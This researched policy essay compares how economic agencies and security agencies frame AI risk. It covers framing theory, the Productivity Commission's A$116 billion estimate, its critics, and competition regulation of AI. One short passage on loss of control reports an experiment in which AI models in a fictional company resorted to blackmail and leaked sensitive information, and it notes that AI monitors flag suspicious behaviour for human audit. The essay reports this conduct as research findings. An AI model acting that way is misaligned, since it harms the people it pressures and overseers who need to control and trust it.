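# How economic ministries and security agencies frame AI risk

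## The agencies, their documents and the idea of a policy frame

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that governments describe depend heavily on which office is writing. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, advised the government to pause work on binding rules for high-risk AI until reviews had shown which harms existing law failed to cover. Ten weeks later Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility of AI systems that escape human control. "It would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm," he said in his annual speech, the *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*.

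The Commission and McCallum did not strictly disagree. The Commission was judging a proposal for legislation, while McCallum proposed no legislation and called himself "on the whole, a tech optimist". A minister could have followed the advice of both. Yet someone who read only the Commission's report would mainly fear bad regulation, while someone who heard only McCallum would think about hostile states and machines that are hard to control. Some of that difference may come from evidence, and some surely comes from the jobs the two organisations have.

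The economic agencies, which include the Commission, are treasuries, finance ministries, productivity bodies and competition regulators. The security agencies, which include MI5, are defence ministries and the intelligence, domestic security and cyber security services.

### What each kind of agency is for

A productivity body is a public advisory body that recommends reforms to raise output and living standards. Australia's, the Productivity Commission, has considerable protection from ministers. The Governor-General appoints its commissioners for fixed periods, it has its own budget, and it reports to Parliament through the Treasurer. The government chooses most of its topics but not its findings. According to the Commission's *How we operate*, its Act requires it to have regard to aims including better productivity, less "unnecessary regulation", internationally competitive industries,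 regional employment, ecological sustainability and the interests of the community generally. National security is not on the list. The Commission could consider catastrophic risks under the interests of the community, since a catastrophe would harm most of those interests, but nothing on the list prompts it to.

Treasuries and finance ministries are closer to power because they run the budget and advise a minister directly, and voters blame them for recessions, deficits and stagnant wages. Competition regulators police cartels, mergers and the conduct of dominant firms. They usually work at arm's length from ministers, but courts can overturn their decisions. Critics accuse them of letting monopolies become entrenched or of blocking harmless deals. The Productivity Commission has been criticised for leaning too far towards growth. In *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory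 agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025), the campaign group Digital Rights Watch complained that the Commission had "swallowed the AI marketing hype". But the Commission would probably not face a parliamentary inquiry for failing to foresee a cyberattack.

MI5 has a different mandate. Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* gives it the function of protecting national security, particularly against threats such as espionage and terrorism, and of safeguarding Britain's economic well-being against threats from people abroad. Section 2 puts its operations under a Director-General whom the Secretary of State appoints. The Act's examples of threats involve human enemies, so an AI system that acts on nobody's behalf fits the general term "national security" better than it fits any of those examples. McCallum also described a limit to MI5's role when he said of China that policy choices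 "are for government, informed by expert security advice".

Security agencies take the blame for attacks they did not stop. After the London bombings of July 2005, which McCallum recalled in his speech, parliamentarians spent years asking whether MI5 had missed a chance to catch the bombers. The agencies also take blame for overreach and secret misconduct, and McCallum acknowledged that the courts had justly criticised MI5 over the previous year. Defence ministries, which prepare the armed forces and answer to a minister and a legislature, face criticism for being unready for war and, in peacetime, for buying equipment that arrives late and costs too much.

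An official who recommends a useless rule can be blamed for the money it wastes, which an economist can estimate, while one who gave no warning of an attack has to explain why. Given these patterns of blame, one would expect economic agencies to guard against needless rules and security agencies to guard against missed warnings, whatever either privately believes about AI. But security agencies also have a reason to limit their warnings, since a service that raises repeated false alarms loses its audience. McCallum prefaced his remarks on AI by acknowledging "the risk of hype and scare-mongering".

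### What the documents have to contain

The rules for a document determine much of its content before anyone starts writing. The Commission's work on AI took the form of an inquiry report, which answers a written request from a minister. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked for reforms with the potential to "materially boost Australia's productivity growth". His terms of reference, reprinted in the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), called for public consultation, an interim report, advice on implementation, and figures for the benefits "where possible". Those figures could cover long-run GDP, gains to households or better services, though Chalmers conceded that some areas are hard to measure. The terms allowed a chapter on catastrophe, but Chalmers had asked which reforms would raise productivity, and the report treated the harms of AI as something to manage along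 the way. It has an appendix that models the benefits of data and digital reforms, but none on the damage that a serious AI failure might do.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, uses market studies under the Enterprise Act 2002 to consider whether something about the supply of goods or services harms consumers, and what remedies might help. It must publish its report within twelve months of issuing a formal notice. The format suits problems such as high prices and locked-in customers, but it is a poor fit for harm to people who neither buy nor sell in the market, which would include the victims of a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help.

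An impact assessment accompanies a specific proposal, often a draft regulation, and compares its gains and losses with those of the alternatives. Australian departments have to answer seven questions, including what the problem is, why government should act, what the net benefit of each option is and how they will evaluate the result. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 instructs agencies to weigh costs and benefits, including those that are hard to quantify, so an assessment can include a risk that has no price. The need for a proposal is a more serious restriction, because a danger that no department has offered to address never gets an impact assessment, however grave it is.

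A threat assessment is an intelligence judgement of what adversaries or hazards could do and how likely that is. Its conventions mostly concern uncertainty. The London defence think tank RUSI reports in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI-enabled tools to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. In British intelligence writing, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 75 per cent. This tells readers roughly how probable the event is but not what it would cost to prevent, whereas an inquiry report tends to give a dollar figure for the benefits of a reform but no probability for the harms.

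A defence strategy matches forces and money to enemies. American law requires the Pentagon's version to set out priority missions, the main threats from states and other actors, and the major investments planned over five years. AI can appear there as a rival's weapon or as something to buy. None of the required topics naturally covers accidents with the military's own AI systems, though the drafters are free to add one that does.

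### Frames

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a now-standard account of framing in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, and so to promote one reading of the matter. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest remedies. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

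The 2025 statements can be divided according to Entman's four functions. For the Commission, the problem is weak productivity growth, which could be prolonged by regulating before anyone has checked the existing law. Forgoing the gains would hurt living standards, and the remedy is a gap analysis, a review of existing law to find harms it does not cover. For McCallum, the problem is harm to the country from people who exploit AI and perhaps one day from AI systems themselves. He considers it reckless to ignore this, but offers little remedy beyond saying that MI5, GCHQ and the government's AI testers should be "thinking deeply". Entman allowed for this, since a frame need not perform all four functions. Officials also tend to leave the moral judgement implicit, so a shorter definition works well enough for government documents: a frame is a way of describing an issue that establishes what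 the problem is, what causes it and which remedies look reasonable.

Entman's best evidence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22 per cent chose the certain one. The effect is probably smaller for a treasury official with a modelling team than for someone answering a one-paragraph question. Entman's point about omission applies better to officials. What a frame leaves out can guide readers as much as what it includes, because people find it easier to dispute a claim on the page than to notice that one is missing.

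He cautioned that a frame can be clearly present in a text without its readers adopting it. Finding a growth frame in a treasury paper therefore does not show that the paper influenced a minister.

### Securitisation

Security agencies use a special kind of frame, and a group of scholars in Copenhagen developed a theory of it in the 1990s. Ole Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the word "security" is best understood as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, an official claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

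Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation in their sense requires someone with authority to declare that a valued thing, often the state, faces a threat to its existence, and to use that threat to justify seeking measures outside the normal rules. It also requires an audience that accepts the claim. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a summary of the theory, explains that without such an audience there is only a "securitising move". It gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do, although only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and build large surveillance programmes.

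The Copenhagen scholars were wary of treating issues as security threats and mostly preferred to return them to ordinary politics, with its public argument and legal limits. Some critics, with climate change in mind, answer that certain dangers are dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. People who fear an AI catastrophe could say the same. The theory cannot settle this dispute because it concerns how officials establish threats in public debate, not how large the threats are.

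By this test McCallum's speech hardly counts as a securitising move. He talked of "Defending the Realm", but he sought no new powers and disclaimed "Hollywood movie scenarios". American talk of a contest with China comes closer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of that talk, argues that a security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. The measure proposed in the American case is removing rules, so security language can lead to fewer restrictions on AI as well as to more.

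### Misuse, accident, loss of control and systemic risk

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by an international group of experts, groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Splitting malfunctions further into accidents and loss of control helps when comparing agencies, because those that worry about faulty products may not address systems that evade their operators.

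Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. McCallum's examples included would-be terrorists trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails while people remain in charge of it. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of a system that gives out misleading information.

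Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily restore that oversight. It can happen passively, when people stop checking decisions that are too fast or too opaque to follow, or actively, when a system works to undermine its overseers. A briefing by the House of Lords Library cites an experiment that illustrates the active kind on a small scale. Researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company, and under stress some of the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. Unlike in a real loss of control, the researchers could end the test at any time.

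Of these terms, systemic risk varies most in meaning. The International AI Safety Report uses it for broad harms to society, and the Australian department gives the labour market as its example. Financial authorities use it more narrowly, for the risk that one failure spreads through the financial system. For example, several large banks might rely on the same AI model to value their assets, and an error in it could lead them all to sell in the same week. The financial meaning is more useful for telling agencies apart, because the broad one covers almost any harm.

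A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would cause mass death, the breakdown of vital services or permanent loss of human control. The term refers to the scale of the harm, whatever its cause. Most misuse and most accidents are minor, but either could in principle be catastrophic.

### AISI and CAISI

Two organisations complicate the division between economic and security agencies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which works largely on research and growth, but McCallum named it alongside MI5 and GCHQ. Its staff test frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable available at the time) for dangerous abilities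 and behaviour. The House of Lords Library describes two teams that work on loss of control. The control team designs and tests safeguards, such as having AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for humans to audit. The alignment team funds research into making systems do what people intend, preferably by methods that need little human supervision.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and it tests, among other things, how useful models are to hackers and weapon-makers. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name. The British replaced it with "security" and the Americans with "standards" and "innovation", though much of their testing is similar.

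### What published documents can and cannot reveal

Security agencies classify much of their thinking. McCallum told his audience that he could not itemise MI5's latest operations and that its best work happens out of public view. A speech like his contains only what MI5 chose to release, so the omission of a risk is weak evidence that nobody at MI5 worries about it. The Productivity Commission publishes its reasoning and opens it to comment, so its report is a much fuller account of its views than an MI5 speech is of MI5's.

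Economic agencies keep some documents secret too. Treasury advice to ministers is usually confidential and may be blunter than what the treasury publishes. Published strategies are also an unreliable guide because they promise more than governments can deliver. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in thirteen African countries and the African Union, warns that public framing can shape an agenda without reflecting what officials later implement.

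Counting themes across documents is an imperfect way to measure governments' priorities. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found economic competitiveness among the aims of 95 per cent of the national AI strategies it covered, and national security in 45 per cent. A national AI strategy is a natural place for economic ambitions, and a government may well keep its security thinking for other papers, some of them secret, so these figures do not show that governments care twice as much about competitiveness. Entman also objected to such counts because they give a passing mention the same weight as a headline.

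The categories also overlap. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports a trial in which two AI models classified a large set of policy documents. The models disagreed mainly over whether a text was about safety or national security, especially when the subject was cyber security. A document on resilience that names no hostile state can reasonably go under either label.

Governments may use the same word to mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which terms were most closely associated with "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the European Union's documents, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. The American texts include an executive order that President Trump revoked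 in January 2025, so the American result is dated. Economic and security agencies within one country could also differ in what they mean by "safety", though Guo and Zhang did not test for this.

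## Treasuries and productivity bodies: lost growth as the main risk

Economic agencies tend to worry first that the government will hold back a technology that would have made people better off. Australia's Productivity Commission has made an unusually full case for this view. Productivity is the amount an economy produces from its workers and equipment, and in the long run it largely determines what wages can buy. In the decade to 2020, Australia's productivity grew at its slowest pace in 60 years. The damage from slow growth, such as pay rises that never come, is real but spread across everybody and hard to see.

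Earlier digital technologies suggest how much AI could add to growth. The Productivity Commission cites estimates that information technology added up to 0.3 percentage points a year to Australian growth in the late 1990s, and that the internet and mobile phones raised output per person by about 3 per cent between 2004 and 2014. If AI does as well or better, each year of delay means lost growth.

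The case also depends on the claim that many of the harms AI can cause are already illegal. Using a cloned voice to steal someone's savings is fraud, which was illegal long before voice cloning existed, and much the same is true of an employer who discriminates with the help of software. The Commission accepts that AI can make such wrongs cheaper to commit and more common, but that may call for better enforcement more than new laws.

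The Commission's main example of the economic costs of new laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In the studies it cites, venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States after the law was introduced, and the number of new apps halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may since have adapted. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in their *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, reply that there is "little, if any, evidence" that privacy law stifles innovation, which is hard to reconcile with those studies. They make a stronger point when they object that the Commission counted the GDPR's costs but left out the harms it probably prevented.

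Planned regulation can also reduce growth before it takes effect, because firms put off investing when they cannot tell what the law will require. An Australian technology industry association told the Commission that unfinished plans for AI law had created a "wait-and-see" effect. Companies have an obvious interest in light regulation, though some, such as the accounting-software firm MYOB, mainly asked for clarity. Repealing a bad rule does not bring back a data centre that went to another country, whereas a government that waits can still legislate later, when it knows more. This argument for waiting assumes that any harm in the meantime can be repaired, so it is much more convincing for faulty hiring software than for a catastrophe.

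### Where the A$116 billion comes from

In its final report, released on 19 December 2025, the Commission estimates that AI will probably raise labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by about 4.3 per cent over ten years. It values the growth at stake at A$116 billion. The law firm Mallesons summarised the report in *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*.

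The calculation starts with multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers or equipment. Published estimates of AI's effect on it range from 0.5 to 13 per cent over a decade. The Commission revised the lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Both the original and the revision use Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the gain within that share.

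| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Efficiency gain in the affected work | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Rise in multifactor productivity over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The biggest change is in the second row. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision at 2022 computing prices, in which each firm built its own system. The Commission expected prices to keep falling. It also assumed that half of AI use would involve ready-made products, which would pay in 90 per cent of cases, and half custom systems, which would pay in 50 per cent, giving an average of 70 per cent. This looks reasonable for chatbots, because a subscription cost around A$40 a month, while a 1 per cent rise in the average Australian worker's productivity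 is worth about A$150.

The efficiency gain differs because Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour. Experiments suggested a labour saving of about 21.5 per cent on affected tasks, which is around 11.5 per cent of total costs because wages make up a little over half of national income. The Commission assumed that half the time AI would also save on equipment, since a firm that needs eight programmers instead of ten also needs fewer laptops and a smaller office. This raises the saving to 16.4 per cent.

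The Commission converted the multifactor productivity gain to labour productivity by dividing 2.3 per cent by labour's share of income, 0.53. The result is 4.3 per cent over the decade, or about 0.42 per cent a year, compounded. That annual rate is somewhat more than information technology contributed at its peak in the 1990s. Applying the ten-year gain to a gross domestic product (GDP) of A$2.67 trillion gives the A$116 billion.

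This is a yearly amount. After ten years, the economy would be producing A$116 billion more each year than it would without AI. The Commission obscures this by describing an extra A$116 billion "over the next decade", and Davis and colleagues read the figure as a ten-year total. If the gain built up evenly, that total would be closer to A$600 billion.

The estimate's reliability depends mostly on the 70 per cent figure. Replacing it with Acemoglu's 23 per cent would reduce the multifactor productivity gain to only about 0.75 per cent. Davis and colleagues cite research that puts the failure rate of data science projects at 80 per cent, and a Danish study of 25,000 workers in which chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours. But the estimate could also be too low, because most of the experiments behind it used early models and the Commission left out faster scientific research, which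 could matter more than everything it counted. The Commission described 2.3 per cent as a likely minimum, which seems fair as a forecast of what the technology can do.

But the estimate measures the effect of AI itself, while the policy question is what effect rules about AI would have. The Commission wrote that it could not estimate the effects of AI reforms directly and offered the A$116 billion as a benchmark. Australia would lose the whole sum only if a rule kept AI out of the country altogether. A rule that delayed all AI adoption by a year would cost roughly A$12 billion in each year of the decade, again assuming that the gain builds up evenly. A rule that added paperwork for makers of hiring software would cost far less.

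### Existing law first

The Commission proposes gap analyses as an alternative to early legislation. Each regulator or department examines how people use AI in its field, or soon will, and whether this raises the risk of serious harm. It identifies who could influence that risk: the developer, the business deploying the system or the user. Then it checks whether existing law can handle the risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or firmer enforcement.

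The Commission takes as its model a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. In 2025 the regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI but identified words that might need amending. For instance, it was unclear who counts as the "manufacturer" of a device when AI is involved. The Australian Treasury found the same problem with "manufacturer" in consumer law. These findings are useful, and a general AI statute might well have missed them.

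The Commission expects reviewers to find several kinds of gap in the law. AI may create a harm that the law doesn't address, or it may be unclear whether an existing law applies to AI. A law may apply, but AI may make breaches far more frequent, or it may be impossible to establish who is liable. The Commission prefers to fix or enforce existing law where possible, and otherwise to pass technology-neutral law, which targets a harm however it comes about. Its example is Australia's 2024 deepfake law, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

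Technology-neutral law lasts longer, because the next technology may cause the same harm. It also avoids the odd incentives of a law that bans discrimination only when AI is used, which would push employers back towards discriminating without it. The Commission concedes that neutrality has limits and cites cars, which Australia regulates through vehicle-specific design rules.

Law written specifically for AI comes last. The Commission's examples are the EU's AI Act and the mandatory guardrails, a set of duties for high-risk AI that Australia's government proposed in 2024. The Commission thought the guardrails were sensible as voluntary advice on testing, risk planning and transparency, but objected to making them compulsory. It argued that the proposal did not account for what existing law could do, and that it regulated procedures, which do not in themselves prevent harm. It also objected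 to the government's suggestion that every general-purpose model above some unspecified technical threshold be treated as high-risk, which could have covered ordinary tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. People who worry about frontier models would answer that covering the systems behind those tools was much of the purpose.

The Commission's advice changed slightly between drafts. Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, described the interim report of 5 August as offering a "less interventionist" vision of regulation. The interim report would have allowed AI-specific law only where existing law could not be extended far enough and technology-neutral law was not feasible. In December the Commission also allowed for cases where neutral law is feasible but "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". This was an important concession,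 because almost any harm can be banned in neutral terms, but it is harder to tell whether the ban would work. The Commission also dropped its separate recommendation to pause the guardrails, which the government had by then abandoned.

Australia's size adds a practical reason for caution. It imports much of its AI, so the Commission would like it to follow international rules where they exist, but so far they do not. By the Commission's count, countries and American states with broad AI laws produce 35 per cent of OECD output, and those with no such law produce 49 per cent. New Zealand has no such law, and its business ministry calls its approach "light-touch and principles-based".

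### Catastrophic risk in the Commission's AI chapter

The final report's chapter on AI regulation mentions catastrophic risk only in passing. The Commission reproduces a list of harms from the International AI Safety Report that includes biological and chemical attacks and loss of control. A heading shortly after the list reads "Few of AI's risks are wholly new issues". The Commission also mentions submissions, including one from the charity Good Ancestors, which warned that AI could make terrorist attacks easier. A footnote describes the 2023 Bletchley agreement, in which 28 countries and the EU accepted that frontier AI poses risks across borders. The Commission does not estimate the likelihood or cost of any of these harms, or say which Australian law would apply.

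One can defend this brevity. The Treasurer had asked for reforms to raise productivity. A new Australian AI Safety Institute was about to start testing models, and the Commission expected it to work with the regulators doing the gap analyses. The Commission's method also allows for catastrophic risk, since a reviewer could still conclude that a danger needs its own law.

The method suits such dangers badly, though. If someone uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, laws against murder and terrorism already apply, and AI makes breaking them more likely. The Commission's first remedies for such cases are better enforcement and heavier penalties. These work tolerably well on fraud, which happens every day and from which the police can learn. They do much less to prevent an attack that need only happen once, by a person who may not expect to survive it. Loss of control poses a further difficulty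 because the Commission wants each review done by an agency with expertise in the relevant uses of AI, and a system that evades its operators is not a use of AI in any regulator's field.

### Jobs, inequality and public money

Economic agencies treat jobs much more carefully. The Commission reports that most forecasters expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. The World Economic Forum, for example, projects that AI and related technologies will create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million worldwide by 2030. Modelling for Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser, shows losses first and gains later. The Commission suggests that if many people lose their jobs, the government may need to pay for retraining on top of unemployment benefits, but it does not say how much that would cost. It also assumes in its A$116 billion estimate that employment and working hours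 stay the same, so a long spell of unemployment would reduce the gain.

American government economists are more hopeful, and more worried about other countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the president's Council of Economic Advisers compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council collects forecasts of AI's effect on GDP that run from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. It argues that AI investment, which boosted American GDP by an annualised 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This argument is weak because the low forecasts concern productivity, and spending on data centres counts towards GDP whether or not the centres make anyone more productive.

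The Council finds mixed evidence on jobs. One study shows employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, while others find no link between exposure and unemployment. The Council takes reassurance from Jevons' paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes workers more productive, firms pass the savings on as lower prices, and customers respond by buying much more, then firms may end up hiring more people. The Council gives the example of radiologists, whose employment is historically high even though some expected AI to replace them.

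The Council says this reassurance would not hold if AI became able to work as independently as people do, or if it raised productivity without creating new demand for labour. But it places artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could perform every intellectual task a human can, "generally outside the scope" of its analysis because an economy with AGI would be so different. It cites a model in which output grows by 45 per cent a year. Excluding AGI is a reasonable way to keep a forecast manageable, but the Council's findings on jobs therefore leave out the case in which jobs would matter most, even though the Council reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling every seven months.

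India's finance ministry, by contrast, worries in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26, that firms will replace workers faster than the economy can provide other jobs. India has a vast workforce, much of it in informal jobs, and a limited safety net. Its large outsourcing industry does the kind of office work that AI may take over. The ministry therefore proposes an AI Economic Council to set the pace of adoption. The council might sort uses of AI into those to deploy now, those to try out and those to defer. Anyone planning a major deployment would first have to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit.

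The ministry looked for early signs of trouble in American data from 2016 to 2025. After December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, employment in professional, business and information services responded less to economic growth than it had before. The ministry found no comparable change elsewhere in the private sector, but cautioned that the pattern does not prove AI was the cause. The low-probability, high-impact event that the chapter considers is an economic one, in which human thinking loses most of its market value. The ministry judges a milder outcome more likely. Safety concerns have a separate section.

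So an economic frame does not always favour faster adoption. The Productivity Commission asks regulators to prove that a new rule is necessary, whereas India's finance ministry would ask companies to prove that a major deployment is worthwhile. The two are closer on legislation. *Economic Survey Urges Reality Check on India's AI Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the ministry as opposed to premature or all-encompassing AI law, and the ministry wants binding duties only where risks are greatest. An earlier edition of the Economic Survey warned companies that careless adoption would bring strong pressure for regulation, according to *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat from AI* in Outlook Business.

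The Indian chapter is also the most direct about public money. It says that competing with leading frontier-model developers would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs", so the ministry would rather spend on smaller systems for particular industries. In Australia, critics raised the subject. Davis and colleagues argue that the gains from AI will go disproportionately to a few large companies, many of which arrange their tax affairs abroad, while individuals, small firms and governments bear the risks. They cite Jobs and Skills Australia's finding that women, older workers, First Nations people and people with disability may face greater risks from AI. The Commission's figure of about A$4,400 per person is an average and doesn't show what any individual will receive. The Commission does mention one way AI could reduce inequality, through tools that help people with disabilities to work.

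### The Gradient Institute's objection

In September 2025 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research charity, challenged the basis of the Commission's approach in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). The institute argues that if "AI" in the draft recommendations were replaced with a new form of transport whose abilities are fixed and well understood, nothing else in them would have to change. It concludes that the recommendations are sound principles for regulating any new technology, rather than for AI in particular, and that they work only if AI resembles other technologies.

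The institute thinks the Commission's approach does not work for the most advanced general-purpose systems. A gap analysis takes time, so it suits a technology that changes slowly, but the scientific review the institute relies on put the likely pace of progress anywhere from slow to "extremely rapid". Reviewing AI one use at a time works for credit scoring, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after the review has finished. The approach also needs regulators who can judge what a system might do, when even its developers understand little of how it works inside. In the institute's view, the Commission did not distinguish these systems from the simple statistical models that banks have used for decades.

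This uncertainty is also a reason to be careful about legislating, since rules written for today's models could be wrong for next year's. The Gradient Institute largely accepts this. It asks first for a national scientific body to study what AI can do and advise the government, and does not insist on broad mandatory rules straight away. Its disagreement with the Commission is therefore less about the guardrails than about whether ordinary regulators would notice a serious danger in time through ordinary reviews.

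The final report partly meets the objection, without naming the institute. The Commission calls the gap analyses urgent, though it sets no deadline, and recommends repeating such reviews as AI changes. It also welcomes the AI Safety Institute, which is to monitor and test new systems and at least resembles the body Gradient wanted. But for a gap analysis, the Commission still instructs reviewers to assess the added risk "in a specific use-case", as it did in the draft. It has not answered the point about general-purpose models, which is probably the strongest of the three.

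### Trust, adoption and the price of harm

Other critics accept growth as the goal and argue that safeguards serve it. Davis and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, say that AI will raise productivity only if businesses know what the law requires, the public trusts AI products and firms adopt them responsibly. AI often requires large investments that are hard to reverse, so companies need to know who will be liable if a system fails. A scandal could also drive customers away and provoke a rushed law that is worse than a carefully considered one.

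They propose a framework law that would supply standard definitions and a method for assessing risk, and require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects unless they can show otherwise. Other statutes could depart from these defaults. While the law was being drafted, a quick gap analysis would cover only the riskiest areas, because reviewing all Australian law would be a "Herculean task" and would prolong the uncertainty that deters businesses.

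The Commission agrees that consistent regulation can promote trust, and that trust makes businesses readier to invest. But it thinks existing law would promote trust and investment better than a new general law. It argues that a new law would overlap with old ones, and that businesses would not know what it meant until courts had ruled on it. Liability problems differ from field to field, so a single rule would be unnecessary in some and inadequate in others. The Commission also objects to drafting the law during the reviews, because the drafters would not yet know which gaps to fill. Business groups mostly sided with the Commission, while unions, children's charities and digital rights groups mostly wanted AI legislation sooner.

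Evidence on who is right is thin. Davis and colleagues cite a study that found their preferred approach the best for productivity, but their own institute had co-written the study and not yet published it. The Commission reports that Australians use AI about as much as people elsewhere, but that Australian businesses seem to lag. Among firms with 200 to 500 employees, 82 per cent use it, compared with 33 per cent of the smallest firms. The Commission concedes that nobody knows how much of the lag is due to policy. Australia's generally low business investment may explain part of it, in which case neither lighter rules nor greater trust would help much.

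Davis and colleagues make a stronger argument when they object that the Commission put a dollar value on the benefits of AI but on none of the harms. By their figures, Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and AI may be adding around A$500 million a year. They also cite Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. It did not use AI, but it shows how much a badly governed system can cost. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion and has had to pay out A$2.4 billion.

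These sums are small compared with the Commission's estimate. A rule that prevented the whole A$500 million in extra scams would not be worth having if it delayed AI adoption across the economy by more than about two weeks. Ordinary financial losses therefore do little to weaken the growth argument against rules that would slow adoption generally. A narrow rule for banks and telephone companies, however, might barely delay adoption and easily pay for itself. Davis and colleagues also argue that some harms, such as chatbots encouraging young people to kill themselves, cannot simply be offset against productivity. They asked the Commission for a full cost-benefit analysis of a permissive approach, a prescriptive one and their own, but the final report does not include this analysis.

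## Competition regulators: market power as the main risk

The Council of Economic Advisers expects firms that save money with AI to pass the savings on as lower prices. Firms do that mainly because a rival would otherwise undercut them. Competition regulators worry that too few companies will compete in AI, because a handful already control what the others need to build and sell it.

A developer of frontier models needs advanced chips, data centres, training data and a way to reach customers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the cloud capacity. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta own many of the phone systems, browsers, office programs and messaging apps through which people find AI products. Several of these companies also sell their own AI, which gives them a reason to disadvantage rival developers. Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) reports that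 Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through pricing, bundling or better access to computing power. Customers would then pay more and have less choice. The paper also cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who describe a "double harm" in which market power lowers the wages of workers displaced by AI and raises the price of AI.

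Merger law should catch some of this early, but lawmakers wrote it with takeovers in mind. A cloud company can invest billions in an AI developer without buying it, on condition that the developer spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. It can also hire a developer's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license its technology. Inflection continued to exist, so the deal was not formally a takeover. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still decided that it counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

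### From studies to cases

The CMA began studying foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, in 2023. Its first report, that September, described a lively market that could still go wrong. By April 2024 it was more worried, and had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that such companies would restrict access to chips and data, steer their existing customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to keep possible challengers from competing with them.

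The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. In January 2024 it used this power to demand details of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of their partners' revenue, some rights of consultation or control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for the developers to change cloud provider and for other start-ups to get computing power, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.
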